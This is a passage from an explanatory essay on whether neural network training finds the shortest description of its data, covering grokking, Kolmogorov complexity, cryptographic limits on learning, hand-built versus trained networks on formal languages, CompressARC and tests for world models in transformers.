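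In experiments, weight decay is useful only within a narrow range of strengths. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a network with about 12,000 weights learned addition modulo 10. It grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, 27% at a strength of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1.0. Failure at high strengths would also be expected under a two-part code, since a large enough penalty on the model outweighs any gain from fitting the data. But the best strength depends heavily on the training set-up. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that the best value for a transformer was 5,000 times that for a simpler network, largely because the two used different versions of gradient descent. The same λ therefore can't correspond to the same penalty per bit in both.

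It is also unclear how much of this applies to language models. Prieto and colleagues cite work by D'Angelo and colleagues (2023) suggesting that weight decay helps large language models by keeping their effective learning rate high and avoiding numerical errors. Neither effect has much to do with short programs. Prieto and colleagues also trained a small language model on Wikipedia text using the modified softmax that made small networks grok. The correct next token was among the model's top five guesses 52% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary softmax.

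### Is the rotation algorithm the shortest one?

The rotation algorithm is shorter than a lookup table but far from the shortest program. A table of all 12,769 answers takes about 87,000 bits, at log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits each. With five frequencies, the rotation algorithm needs a cosine and a sine at each frequency for each of the 113 numbers, once for the input and once for the output. That makes 2,260 values, or about 18,000 bits at 8 bits each, plus the layers that combine them. The expression (a+b)%113 computes the same answers in nine characters, or 72 bits, in an ordinary programming language.

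Nobody has shown that the rotation algorithm is the shortest even among the solutions the same network could represent, which is arguably the fairer comparison because a transformer has no built-in operation for remainders. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that networks with different architectures share a general strategy. They combine several coarse clues about the answer, and the number of clues needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The circuits that compute the clues can still differ a great deal. Each circuit might be the shortest for its architecture, but the shared strategy does not show that it is.

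The actual networks take many more bits to describe than the idealised algorithm. Those that DeMoss and colleagues trained on addition had roughly 225,000 weights, or about 7 million bits at 32 bits each. The researchers report that their method compresses networks 30 to 40 times better than simpler approaches. If that factor applies here, a finished network still takes around 200,000 bits, more than twice as many as the complete table of answers. The training set contained only a fifth of those answers, or about 17,000 bits. None of the compressed networks was small enough to give a meaningful guarantee about errors on new data. Although the networks had learned a method much shorter than a table, by the best available measurement their weights still took more bits to describe than the data.

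## Could any practical training method find the shortest description?

The networks that learned addition had far longer descriptions than the nine-character program, and a change of training method shortened them somewhat. Better methods may shorten them further, but there are limits on every method a computer can run. Some are proven, and others depend on unproved assumptions from cryptography.

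### No algorithm always finds it

No program can calculate K(x), the length of the shortest program for x, for every string x. Suppose a program C could. Then a program B could go through all strings in order, use C to calculate K(x) for each, and print the first string for which K(x) exceeds a million bits. Such a string must exist, because there are only finitely many programs of up to a million bits and each prints at most one string. B consists of C, a short loop and the number 1,000,000, so if C takes 50,000 bits, B takes perhaps 51,000. B would then be a 51,000-bit program for a string that has no program of a million bits or fewer, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for a longer C if the threshold is raised, because writing down a threshold of n takes only about log₂ n bits.

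Training is also an algorithm. If some training method always found the shortest program for its data, the length of its result would be K(x), and the method could serve as C. Even a method that always came within a factor of ten is impossible, because B could use it to search for a string whose result is longer than ten million bits, which would guarantee that the string's complexity is above a million bits.

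In 1974, Gregory Chaitin proved that for any formal system of mathematics there is a number L such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has complexity greater than L. Finzi and colleagues note that L is often no more than a few thousand bits. Nobody could therefore prove that a network with gigabytes of weights is part of the shortest description of its training data, even if it were.

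These theorems only rule out a method that succeeds on every data set. A training method could still find the shortest program for many data sets, possibly including human text.

### Adding a time limit

K(x) is uncomputable partly because some programs run for a very long time before printing anything, and there is no general way to tell which of them will ever stop. A time limit removes this obstacle. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) study the time-bounded complexity Kʳ(x), which is the length of the shortest program that prints x within r steps. As r grows, Kʳ(x) drops whenever the limit becomes long enough for a shorter but slower program to finish. They prove that, under certain assumptions about how strings arise, the chance of another drop shrinks exponentially with the gap since the last one. A long stretch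 without a drop is therefore evidence, but not proof, that no shorter program remains.

One can compute Kʳ(x) by running every program shorter than x for r steps, but there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs shorter than 1,000 bits. Nobody has proved that a much faster method is impossible. A proposed program is easy to check by running it for r steps and comparing its output with x. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that can be solved in polynomial time. If P equals NP, a polynomial-time algorithm can find the shortest program that produces x within a polynomial time limit.

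In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics. He believes the two classes differ but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm, including a neural network with any possible setting of its weights, fails on some problem in NP. Claims that short descriptions are hard to find therefore rest on an unproved assumption.

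### A billion bits from a 128-bit seed

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer one. It is secure if no efficient test can distinguish its output from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. A good cipher can be used to build a secure generator by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. If each encryption yields 128 bits, about 7.8 million encryptions produce a billion bits.

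If the generator takes 10,000 bits to write down, the generator and a 128-bit seed together describe the billion bits in 10,128 bits, about one hundred-thousandth of their length. The program also runs quickly, so the time-bounded complexity is just as small.

A learner without the seed can't use any of this. In 1982 Andrew Yao showed that a generator passes every efficient test exactly when no efficient method can predict its next bit noticeably better than chance. Trying all 2¹²⁸ seeds (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) isn't feasible, because a machine that tried a billion billion per second would need about ten trillion years. A guess with 127 of the 128 bits right produces output that looks unrelated to the data, so a learner can't approach the seed gradually, and gradient descent would have no slope to follow.

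A network trained on this string would therefore still use a full bit to encode each new bit. It could memorise the bits it had seen, but that would only move them from the encoded data into the weights. The total would stay near a billion bits, about 100,000 times the minimum.

In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow (2026) proves a result that holds however a model was trained. It applies when the data are n-bit outputs of a secure generator, each from a fresh random seed, and the model calculates probabilities efficiently and never gives a string an extremely small probability. If such a model encodes these outputs in n bits or fewer on average, as a model of fair coin flips would, it must be almost identical to the coin-flip model. The KL divergence between the two is smaller than 1/n^c for every constant c, once n is large enough.

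The proof uses the model's code length as a test. No code can encode truly random strings in fewer than n bits on average. If the model encoded the generator's outputs in noticeably fewer bits than random strings, its code length would distinguish the two, and the generator would not be secure. So the model must encode random strings in almost exactly n bits as well, which is possible only if it treats them almost as fair coin flips. Fortnow argues that trained networks meet the theorem's conditions, partly because softmax never assigns a probability of zero. On his account, machine learning handles processes too complex to compute by representing them as chance.

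### Learning rules from examples

Cryptography also limits how well a learner can find a rule from labelled examples. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that an efficient general method for learning small circuits would break cryptography, as Fortnow recounts.

Their argument uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. An attacker can make any number of training examples by encrypting random messages and labelling each encrypted message with one bit of the original. A small circuit containing the secret key can compute the label from the encrypted message. If a learner could predict the label even slightly better than chance, the attacker could use it to learn something about messages they were not supposed to be able to read. This holds whatever form the learner's answer takes, including a neural network. The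 original proof relied on the assumed difficulty of breaking RSA, a widely used encryption system, and of related problems such as factoring large numbers.

### A problem that defeats the gradient

Gradient descent has a further weakness on a problem that other methods solve easily. Each example has 100 inputs that are either 0 or 1, and its label records whether a secret subset of those inputs contains an odd number of 1s. This labeling rule is called a parity function, and it takes 100 bits to specify, one for each input. Every example gives a linear equation in 100 unknowns, with addition modulo 2. With slightly more than 100 examples, Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the subset almost at once.

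Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah explained in 2017 why gradients are of so little use here. Let h(x) be the correct label, written as +1 or −1, and p(x) the network's output. For the loss ½(p − h)², averaged over all inputs, the gradient for a weight w is

E[p(x) g(x)] − E[h(x) g(x)], where g(x) = ∂p(x)/∂w

Only the second term depends on the secret subset, and it measures the correlation between h and g. The 2¹⁰⁰ possible parity functions are uncorrelated with each other, so the squares of g's correlations with them add up to at most the mean square of g. For a typical subset, the correlation is therefore at most about 2⁻⁵⁰, or 10⁻¹⁵, of the typical size of g. Sampling noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting such a small signal would take around 2¹⁰⁰ examples.

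The gradient is therefore almost the same whichever subset is correct. If the subset is known to contain exactly three inputs, there are only 161,700 possibilities and the signal is far stronger, so experiments on parity often use small subsets.

This proof applies when the training procedure averages gradients over many examples or when noise hides very small differences. But in 2020 Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved that SGD with small batches, on a specially built network of polynomial size, can learn anything that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities.

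The gradient from a single example contains information about that example, so one can design a network in which each training step stores an example in the weights. Other parts of the network run a chosen learning algorithm on the stored examples. If that algorithm is Gaussian elimination, the network learns parities. Abbe and Sandon showed that the construction tolerates some noise in the gradients. They also showed that no such construction can work for every learnable problem once the batches are large enough.

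This shows that nothing about SGD itself prevents it from matching other efficient learners. But it gives little support to step 2 of the compression argument, because the designer has to build the learning algorithm into the network before training, and there is no reason to expect ordinary random weights to contain one. The construction also cannot predict the output of a secure generator, since no efficient algorithm can.

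### Which assumptions still stand?

| Result | What it assumes | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm computes K(x) | Nothing unproved | Theorem |
| Large-batch gradients cannot feasibly find large random parities | Nothing unproved | Theorem |
| SGD on special networks can match any efficient learner | Nothing unproved | Theorem |
| No efficient learner predicts a secure generator | One-way functions exist | Open, widely believed |
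| Learning small circuits is infeasible (original proof) | RSA or a related problem is hard | Open, no publicly known efficient attack on ordinary computers |

One can build a secure generator from any one-way function (easy to compute but infeasible to invert). If P equals NP, no such functions exist.

None of these results assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. It stated that every algorithm for this problem needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm reduces the exponent to roughly n log log n/√(log n). This grows more slowly than n, but the number of steps still grows faster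 than any polynomial. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation.

One-way functions need to resist only polynomial-time attacks, so they can exist even though the hypothesis is false. The refutation matters even less in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the OpenAI algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

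Recent attacks on public-key cryptography are more relevant to Kearns and Valiant's original proof. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the systems. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the US government's advice that a common type of elliptic-curve cryptography is probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, and he considers RSA a possible stopgap. A large enough quantum computer would break RSA anyway.

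Other proofs base the hardness of learning on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Klivans and Sherstov gave one in 2006 for rules that a simple two-layer network can represent. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, November 2026), by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found a quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure, but no improved attack of any kind on mainstream systems without that structure. Klivans and Sherstov used lattices without it. The billion-bit example needs only a secure cipher with a secret key, not RSA or lattices.

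### The shortest description a computer can use

Someone who accepts these limits can still defend a modified claim, in which training finds the shortest description that is usable within a computing budget. Epiplexity, the measure that Finzi and colleagues introduced, makes this target precise. Let X be the data, treated as random, and let P be a program that can assign a probability to any possible value of X within T steps. Let P\* be the program that minimises

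|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The length of P\* is the epiplexity of X, and the expected code length of the data under P\* is its time-bounded entropy.

Finzi and colleagues prove that n-bit outputs of a secure pseudorandom generator with random seeds have a time-bounded entropy of almost exactly n bits and a nearly constant epiplexity. The outputs' Shannon entropy is only the length of the seed. By these new measures, the outputs are noise with almost nothing to learn, as they would be for a practical learner.

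As with AlphaZero, the best model within the budget can be more complicated than the process that produced the data. In Conway's Game of Life, a few rules determine how cells on a grid switch on and off. But a learner with a small budget may do better by learning the patterns that emerge, such as gliders, which are groups of cells that move across the grid while keeping their shape.

However, the theory guarantees very little epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. For a billion bits, that logarithm is about 30. Evidence that real data contain much more structure than this has to come from measurements.

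The team trained neural networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and looked for the shortest two-part code at each computing budget. They estimated the information in a network either from the area under its loss curve or by requential coding. In requential coding, a teacher network learns from the real data and generates artificial examples, and a student network trains on those. Each example adds bits according to how far the student's predictions differ from the teacher's, and the total is the length of an explicit code for the student. The area under the loss curve usually gives a larger figure, but the two methods often rank datasets similarly.

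In one set of experiments, the researchers changed the order in which the networks saw the parts of the data. In Shannon's and Kolmogorov's theories, the total information is essentially the same in any order. Yet some orders gave a worse training loss, higher epiplexity (a measure of how much structure a model has extracted) and better results on other tasks. Higher epiplexity also went with better generalisation to new kinds of data. The researchers offer this as a reason why pretraining on text transfers more broadly than pretraining on images, but add that the extracted structure may still be useless for a particular task.

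### Does training find this minimum?

The budget in the definition limits how long P\* may run, but not how long finding P\* may take. Fortnow gives an example in which the best model is short and fast, but no efficient training method can find it. Each item of data is a 128-bit block encrypted with the same secret key, followed by the original block. A model that contains the key can decrypt the first half of each item and predict the second half with certainty, so it needs 128 bits per item, while a model without the key needs 256.

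Including the key in the model saves 128 million bits over a million items and lengthens the model by only 128 bits plus a short decryption program. A training method that found this model would have broken the cipher. The claim that training finds the minimum therefore still fails when a time-bounded description replaces Kolmogorov complexity.

The epiplexity experiments could not test that claim either. Finzi and colleagues say that searching all programs is intractable, so they measure networks that gradient descent has already found. Their estimates can show that a description of a certain length exists, but not that it is the shortest. They also mention the option of restricting the definition to models that a given training procedure can reach with a given architecture. The claim that training finds the shortest description would then be almost true by definition, and it would no longer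 rule out a much shorter model that training cannot reach.

A more useful claim would be that training finds a description about as short as any practical method could find. Ciphers are consistent with this claim because no practical method can find their short descriptions. Parities are a counterexample for large-batch gradient descent, because Gaussian elimination quickly finds a 100-bit rule that has almost no effect on the gradient. Abbe and Sandon's theorem shows that SGD can avoid this failure on a network built for the purpose, but nobody has proved anything similar for an ordinary transformer trained on text.

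Ciphers and large parities are also unusual data. Encrypted strings and passwords are a small part of human text, and no one has proved how much of the remaining structure gradient descent cannot find.

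## Does gradient descent find the shortest solution when we know what it is?

For most data, nobody knows the shortest description, so it's impossible to say how far a trained network is from it. But for a few small tasks, researchers can write a compact solution by hand and encode it in a network's weights. If training produces a much longer description than the hand-built one, it has not found the shortest description, even if the shortest is unknown.

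### An ideal objective for transformers

The ordinary loss leaves out the length of the model, so a fair test needs an objective that includes it. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Peter Shaw and colleagues at Google prove that an ideal objective of this kind exists for transformers. Their proof turns a transformer into an interpreter for short programs. Most of its weights simulate a universal computer, and a row of extra tokens in front of the input stores the program, one bit per token. The sender and receiver share a prior under which sending a program of ℓ bits takes ℓ bits plus a fixed number for the interpreter. As the number of layers and extra tokens grows, the shortest total length of model and data under this code comes within a constant of the shortest under any other two-part code, whatever the data.

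Gradient descent also needs an objective that changes smoothly with the weights. Shaw and colleagues use a variational code whose prior has several humps instead of one. Training can move the humps and change their widths. When the weights cluster around a few values, the humps can shrink to narrow peaks at those values, and describing a weight then takes little more than specifying its peak. With two equal peaks, at −1 and +1, each weight takes one bit, so the code for a stored program is exactly as long as the program. Tokens that the program doesn't use add nothing to the code, because their weights can stay spread out across the prior. Weight decay corresponds to a prior with a single hump, under which storing one bit of a program takes more than one bit.

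If all the layers share the same weights, this smooth objective has the same theoretical guarantee. But the guarantee applies to its minimum, which training may not reach.

The team tested this on a version of parity in which the network has to decide whether a whole sequence of 0s and 1s, not a secret subset of it, contains an odd number of 1s. A short program can do this by reading the sequence and flipping a single stored bit at each 1. The researchers used a compiler called ALTA to translate such a program into the weights of a 42-layer transformer, which handles one digit per layer. The training data were 100,000 sequences of up to 20 digits, and the test sequences had 21 to 40 digits. All the networks in the table labelled the training sequences correctly.

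| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the model | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

Sending the 100,000 labels without any model would take about 100,000 bits. The network that started from random weights takes 28 times as many, so under this code it doesn't compress its labels. The hand-built network takes less than 1% as many.

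The objective gives the hand-built network a total about 3,200 times shorter than the trained network's, so it ranks the two solutions correctly, and the search failed to find the better one. Replacing Adam, the variant of gradient descent in the main experiment, with plain SGD did not help. The model still took 2.4 million bits, and the training labels took 158,000 bits, more than they take with no model.

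To find out what went wrong, Shaw and colleagues trained a much smaller network, with 148 weights, to copy four binary digits from its input to its output. A hand-built solution that uses only the values 0, 20 and −10 took 99 bits, or about two-thirds of a bit per weight. The best network trained from random weights also copied every digit correctly, but took 337 bits. Its prior had merged into one broad hump. This collapse may sustain itself, because under a broad hump no value takes far fewer bits than its neighbours, so little pushes the weights towards a few shared values. Without such clusters, there may then be nothing to split the hump into peaks again.

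The researchers say the collapse is one possible cause, and they did not try every way of initialising the prior. They also point out that a small network on an artificial task is far from the conditions of their theorem, whose constant becomes negligible only for large models and complex data.

### Networks that count

Researchers in Paris and Tel Aviv had already run similar tests on recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a memory from each step to the next. The tasks came from formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules. For example, the language aⁿbⁿ contains every string of a's followed by the same number of b's, so a network has to count the a's to predict the next symbol perfectly.

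In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) measured a network's length by writing out its units, connections and weights in a fixed code. The code represents each weight as a fraction, so 2/5 is short and a fraction with large numbers is long. Because this length jumps when a weight changes slightly, gradient descent can't minimise it. The team instead used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those with shorter total codes.

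Starting from 125,000 random networks, the search found a network for aⁿbⁿ with a single counter, which goes up by one at each a and down by one at each b. The researchers proved that it works for strings of any length, with a negligible error in the probabilities. They also proved that another network, which learned binary addition from 400 examples, adds all numbers correctly. For comparison, they trained ordinary recurrent networks by gradient descent in 84 configurations, with up to 128 units in the memory. None reached 100% accuracy on any of the tasks.

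The genetic search failed on Dyck-2, the language of correctly nested round and square brackets. This language requires a stack, a memory that returns the most recent item first. The best network the search found had a total code length of 148,497 bits, while a hand-built one had 147,804. As in the parity experiment, the right solution scored better on the objective, but the search didn't find it. A half-finished stack may be no better than none, in which case small improvements won't lead to a working one.

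Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, examined which solutions the usual training objectives favour. They built an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, by hand to count perfectly for aⁿbⁿ (n a's followed by n b's). They then trained LSTMs of the same size by gradient descent in 3,360 configurations and kept the best. The training strings had at most 21 a's. The best trained network handled strings with up to 72 a's, but beyond that accepted strings that were one b short. On strings with up to 1,500 a's, it got 77.3% of the fully predictable symbols right, while the hand-built network got all of them right.

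These two networks have almost the same training loss, about 0.358, because only about one in 200 billion strings from the grammar has 73 or more a's. Only a penalty on the model can therefore favour the hand-built network, which counts perfectly. The L2 penalty, the sum of squared weights, favours the trained network instead, because the hand-built one needs weights of 127 and more to keep its internal switches fully open or shut. With an L2 penalty at a strength of 0.1, the lowest value of the objective was about 37,000 near the hand-built network and 42 near the trained one. The fraction code favours the hand-built network, with 3,920 compared with 5,880 for the trained one, because 127 takes few bits to write despite its size.

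The team could examine only a small region around each network, so a perfect counter with smaller weights might exist elsewhere. They also found that the description-length objective is jagged around the hand-built network, which makes it unsuitable for gradient descent.

### Starting from a perfect network

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, made the test easier by starting the search at a known solution. They built perfect networks for six languages and checked whether the networks stayed perfect after further optimisation. The languages were aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ, Dyck-1 (nested brackets of one kind), Dyck-2, nested sums such as ((1+1)+(1+1)), and a fragment of English with sentences like "dogs think that dogs sleep".

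In the main experiment, a genetic algorithm could change both the weights and the architecture. The researchers compared the fraction code with L2, L1 (the sum of the absolute weights), and no penalty except a cap on the network's size. The table shows the percentage by which the final network's loss on a test set exceeded the best possible loss. A value can be slightly negative because the test sets leave out very long strings.

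| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Dyck-2 | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| English fragment | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

The description-length penalty did best on every language. When only the weights could change, it stayed within 1% of the optimum on all six, while L2 was as much as 39% above it.

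Even so, the network with the shortest total description was not always perfect. On Dyck-2, the search replaced the 579-bit starting network with a 327-bit one that makes small errors but needs only 9 more bits to encode the training data. In the weights-only experiment, the search found a 490-bit network that predicts as well as the original, but its total is longer than that of the imperfect network. The 490-bit network would have the shorter total only with about 19 times as much training data. When data are scarce, the shortest description may be an approximation, as with shortcuts in image classification.

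Since gradient descent can't minimise the fraction code, Abudy and colleagues ran it only with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or no penalty, on three of the languages. Every run moved away from the perfect starting weights. On Dyck-1, the test loss rose from 0.8% above the optimum to 4.4% with L2 and 5.0% with L1, but only to 1.0% with no penalty. The estimated length of the weights rose at least twentyfold on all three languages, for example from 148 bits to about 4,900 on Dyck-1.

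That rise in length overstates the damage. Moving a weight from 0.1 to 0.103 turns the fraction 1/10 into 103/1000, which takes many more bits to encode but may barely change the network's behaviour. The team also tried each penalty at only one strength, although the grokking experiments suggest that weight decay helps only within a narrow range of strengths. The gradient-descent runs show that standard penalties can pull a network away from an exact rule, but not whether gradient descent would keep the rule under a smooth version of the description-length penalty.

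### What the shortest network would achieve

Theory gives a strong reason to want the shortest network. In *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026) consider data labelled by a short program in a simple language with loops, conditions and basic arithmetic. They prove that such a program translates into a network with a short description. They also prove that, given enough examples, the shortest network that fits them all will very probably be right on nearly all new examples from the same source.

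Prime numbers are one example. Suppose someone draws n whole numbers at random from 1 to N and labels each as prime or not. The shortest network that fits these labels has an average error rate of at most a constant times (ln N)/n, although nothing in the method refers to primes or factors. A network that always answered "not prime" would be wrong about 1/ln N of the time, so the bound improves on that when n is much larger than (ln N)².

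The proof counts short networks. As *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains, at most 2ᵏ predictors can have descriptions of k bits or fewer. A network that is wrong on a fraction ε of cases fits n random examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If a correct network takes k bits, the shortest one that fits takes no more than k, so the chance that its error rate exceeds ε is at most

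2ᵏ × (1 − ε)ⁿ

For a correct 870-bit network and 100,000 examples, the bound puts the chance of an error rate above 0.7% at less than one in a hundred. For a 2.8-million-bit network, it gives no guarantee without millions of examples.

The bound in the paper itself is much looser. For primes, it includes the factor L³V² ln(N²), where L = 11 is the number of statements in the program, V = 9 is the number of variables, and N is the upper limit on the numbers considered. When N is a million, this factor is about 3 million, so the guarantee requires more examples than there are numbers, even before including an unspecified constant. When N is a trillion, the factor is only about 6 million, and the guarantee could be useful.

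Chatterjee and Sudijono acknowledge that their theorem gives no way to find the shortest network except brute-force search and does not cover networks trained by gradient descent. The theorem also covers only new examples from the same source as the training data, so it would not guarantee success on sequences longer than the training ones.

This argument also applies to networks that aren't the shortest. By the same count, a network that fits the data but takes twice as many bits needs roughly twice as many examples for the same guarantee. *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression* (2026) notes that exact minimisation is often unrealistic and investigates when approximate minimisation still gives reliable predictions. Such results support the weaker version of the compression argument, in which training only tends towards short descriptions. But the parity network, at 2.8 million bits compared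 with 870, was too long for such a guarantee to apply.

### Gradient descent on visual puzzles

Gradient descent has had some success with an objective based on description length. Each visual puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must produce the missing second grid of a final pair. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) train a new network from random weights for each puzzle, using no other data. They call the method CompressARC.

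The network has 76,000 weights and turns an array of random numbers into all the grids of the puzzle, including the missing one. Gradient descent adjusts both the weights and the distribution of the random numbers to minimise

KL(distribution of the array ‖ standard noise) + bits needed to encode the known grids

The KL term measures how much information about the puzzle the array contains. The missing grid does not enter the loss, so the network fills it in using whatever patterns helped to reproduce the known grids.

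CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles, with 2,000 training steps and two guesses per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that it took about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single graphics card. A standard image network, also trained on each puzzle alone, solved 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles. OpenAI's o3, trained on internet-scale data, scored 87.5% on a separate set of puzzles in 2024.

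One puzzle requires the solver to colour boxes according to their position in the grid. After training, only 4 of the array's 18 parts still contained information. They stored the positions of the lines between the boxes and which colour belonged to which direction, much as a person might write down the rule. In some repeat runs, one of these four parts also lost its information, and the network then usually failed. The loss favours removing information from the array, but gradient descent can remove information the solution needs.

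Liao and Gu describe CompressARC as a search for a short program, which contains a separate set of weights for every puzzle. The method keeps the array short, but its loss has no term for the weights, so they can become arbitrarily complicated. At 16 bits each, 76,000 weights take 1.2 million bits, while eight uncompressed grids of 10 by 10 cells in ten colours take only about 2,700 bits. Counted this way, the full description is hundreds of times longer than the puzzle.

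Much of CompressARC's performance probably comes from the design of its network. The network treats all colours, rotations, reflections and orderings of the examples alike, and it has built-in operations such as shifting a pattern by one cell. Liao and Gu call the architecture heavily engineered, and they used the training puzzles to improve it. The standard image network differed in both design and objective, so the comparison does not show how much of the 20% comes from minimising description length. CompressARC is good evidence that gradient descent can find short, useful descriptions within a well-chosen set of possibilities, but its designers chose that set by hand.

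### Do small tasks tell us about large models?

A single task on which gradient descent misses a far shorter solution refutes the claim that it always finds the shortest description. It might still come much closer on human text, but we can't run the same test there because we don't have a compact solution to compare with.

Small networks may also be unusually hard to train. The hand-built LSTM has a memory of only three numbers, and gradient descent might need spare capacity that the finished solution doesn't use. Larger memories did not lead to perfect counting in the 2021 experiments, but 128 units is tiny by current standards. Unlike in parity, an approximate rule can be very useful in predicting text. A network that roughly tracks an author's topic will predict better than one that ignores it, so gradient descent can improve the rule gradually. Learning a stack offers fewer useful intermediate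 steps.

Abudy and colleagues argue that the lesson carries over to natural language. If a network can't learn a simple grammar that it can represent, they think it may approximate natural language extremely well but is unlikely to capture its underlying structure fully. They acknowledge that their tasks are small, and they did not test transformers.

The LSTM comparison is the best reason to take the small tasks seriously. The perfect counter and the trained network had almost the same loss, so fitting the data barely favored the counter. More text would expose some of these errors, but only as often as the relevant cases occur. The ordinary loss doesn't count the length of a language model's weights, and even the total code length includes them only as a small part when there is a lot of training text per weight. A language model could therefore predict text almost as well as possible while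 its internal description remained much longer than necessary.

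## Do large networks learn one compact model of the world or many local rules?

A network can predict well even if its description is much longer than necessary, so good predictions do not reveal what it contains. The compression argument depends on those contents, because step 3 holds that the shortest description of human text includes a model of the text's source, and step 4 holds that trained networks contain one too. Nobody can write down the source of human text, but researchers know the exact source of some simpler data, such as simulated planets and board games, and can look for it in networks trained to predict that data. They may instead find many local rules, each of which works in a narrow range of cases.

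### Kepler and the stenographer

Tycho Brahe spent two decades recording the positions of the planets, and Johannes Kepler reduced the records to three laws. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, compare Kepler with an imaginary stenographer who shortens Brahe's catalogue by rewriting it in shorthand. Kepler's laws also predict where Venus will be next month, because they capture a pattern in the motion of the planets. The shorthand captures only patterns in Brahe's notation, so it would shorten another catalogue written in the same way but could not predict the position of Venus.

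Compression alone therefore does not determine which structure a system has learned. Queloz and Beckmann ask whether a language model's compression reflects the world that the text describes or only relations among the words. They add that structure in text can itself be deep, since English grammar is a far richer pattern than a table of common word pairs.

To look for a model of the world inside a network, one needs a definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, start with the state of the world, W, and the network's internal activity, Z. The network contains a world model M if

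M = φ(W) = g(Z)

where φ is a summary of the world that people can understand and g is a simple function, usually a linear one. For a robot vacuum cleaner, W is the living room and M might be the robot's position on a floor plan. The function g has to be simple because a complicated one could work out the position by itself, whatever the network had done.

A world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. Counts of which words appear near each other already contain a rough linear model of facts such as which city is the capital of which country, so we would learn little about a network trained on such counts by finding that model inside it. Perfect predictions don't show that a network has learned a world model either, since a lookup table can give every position in a game of tic-tac-toe.

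This definition covers the current state of the world but not the laws by which it changes. A different test is behavioural. A network that has learned the laws behind its data should use them when it learns a related task from a few examples.

### A network that predicts planets

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, applied this test to planetary motion. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, leaving out the slight pull of the planets on one another. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that positions became tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next one. It predicted the orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect.)

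They then trained the network further to predict the force between a planet and its star, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples, the network predicted the others poorly. The team also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its answers. For five separate samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five did not include the distance at all. When a model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

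The comparison is slightly uneven because a network that sees only positions has little information about the planet's mass, which hardly affects the planet's path when its star is far heavier. This lack of information cannot explain why the distance dropped out, because the distance follows from the coordinates.

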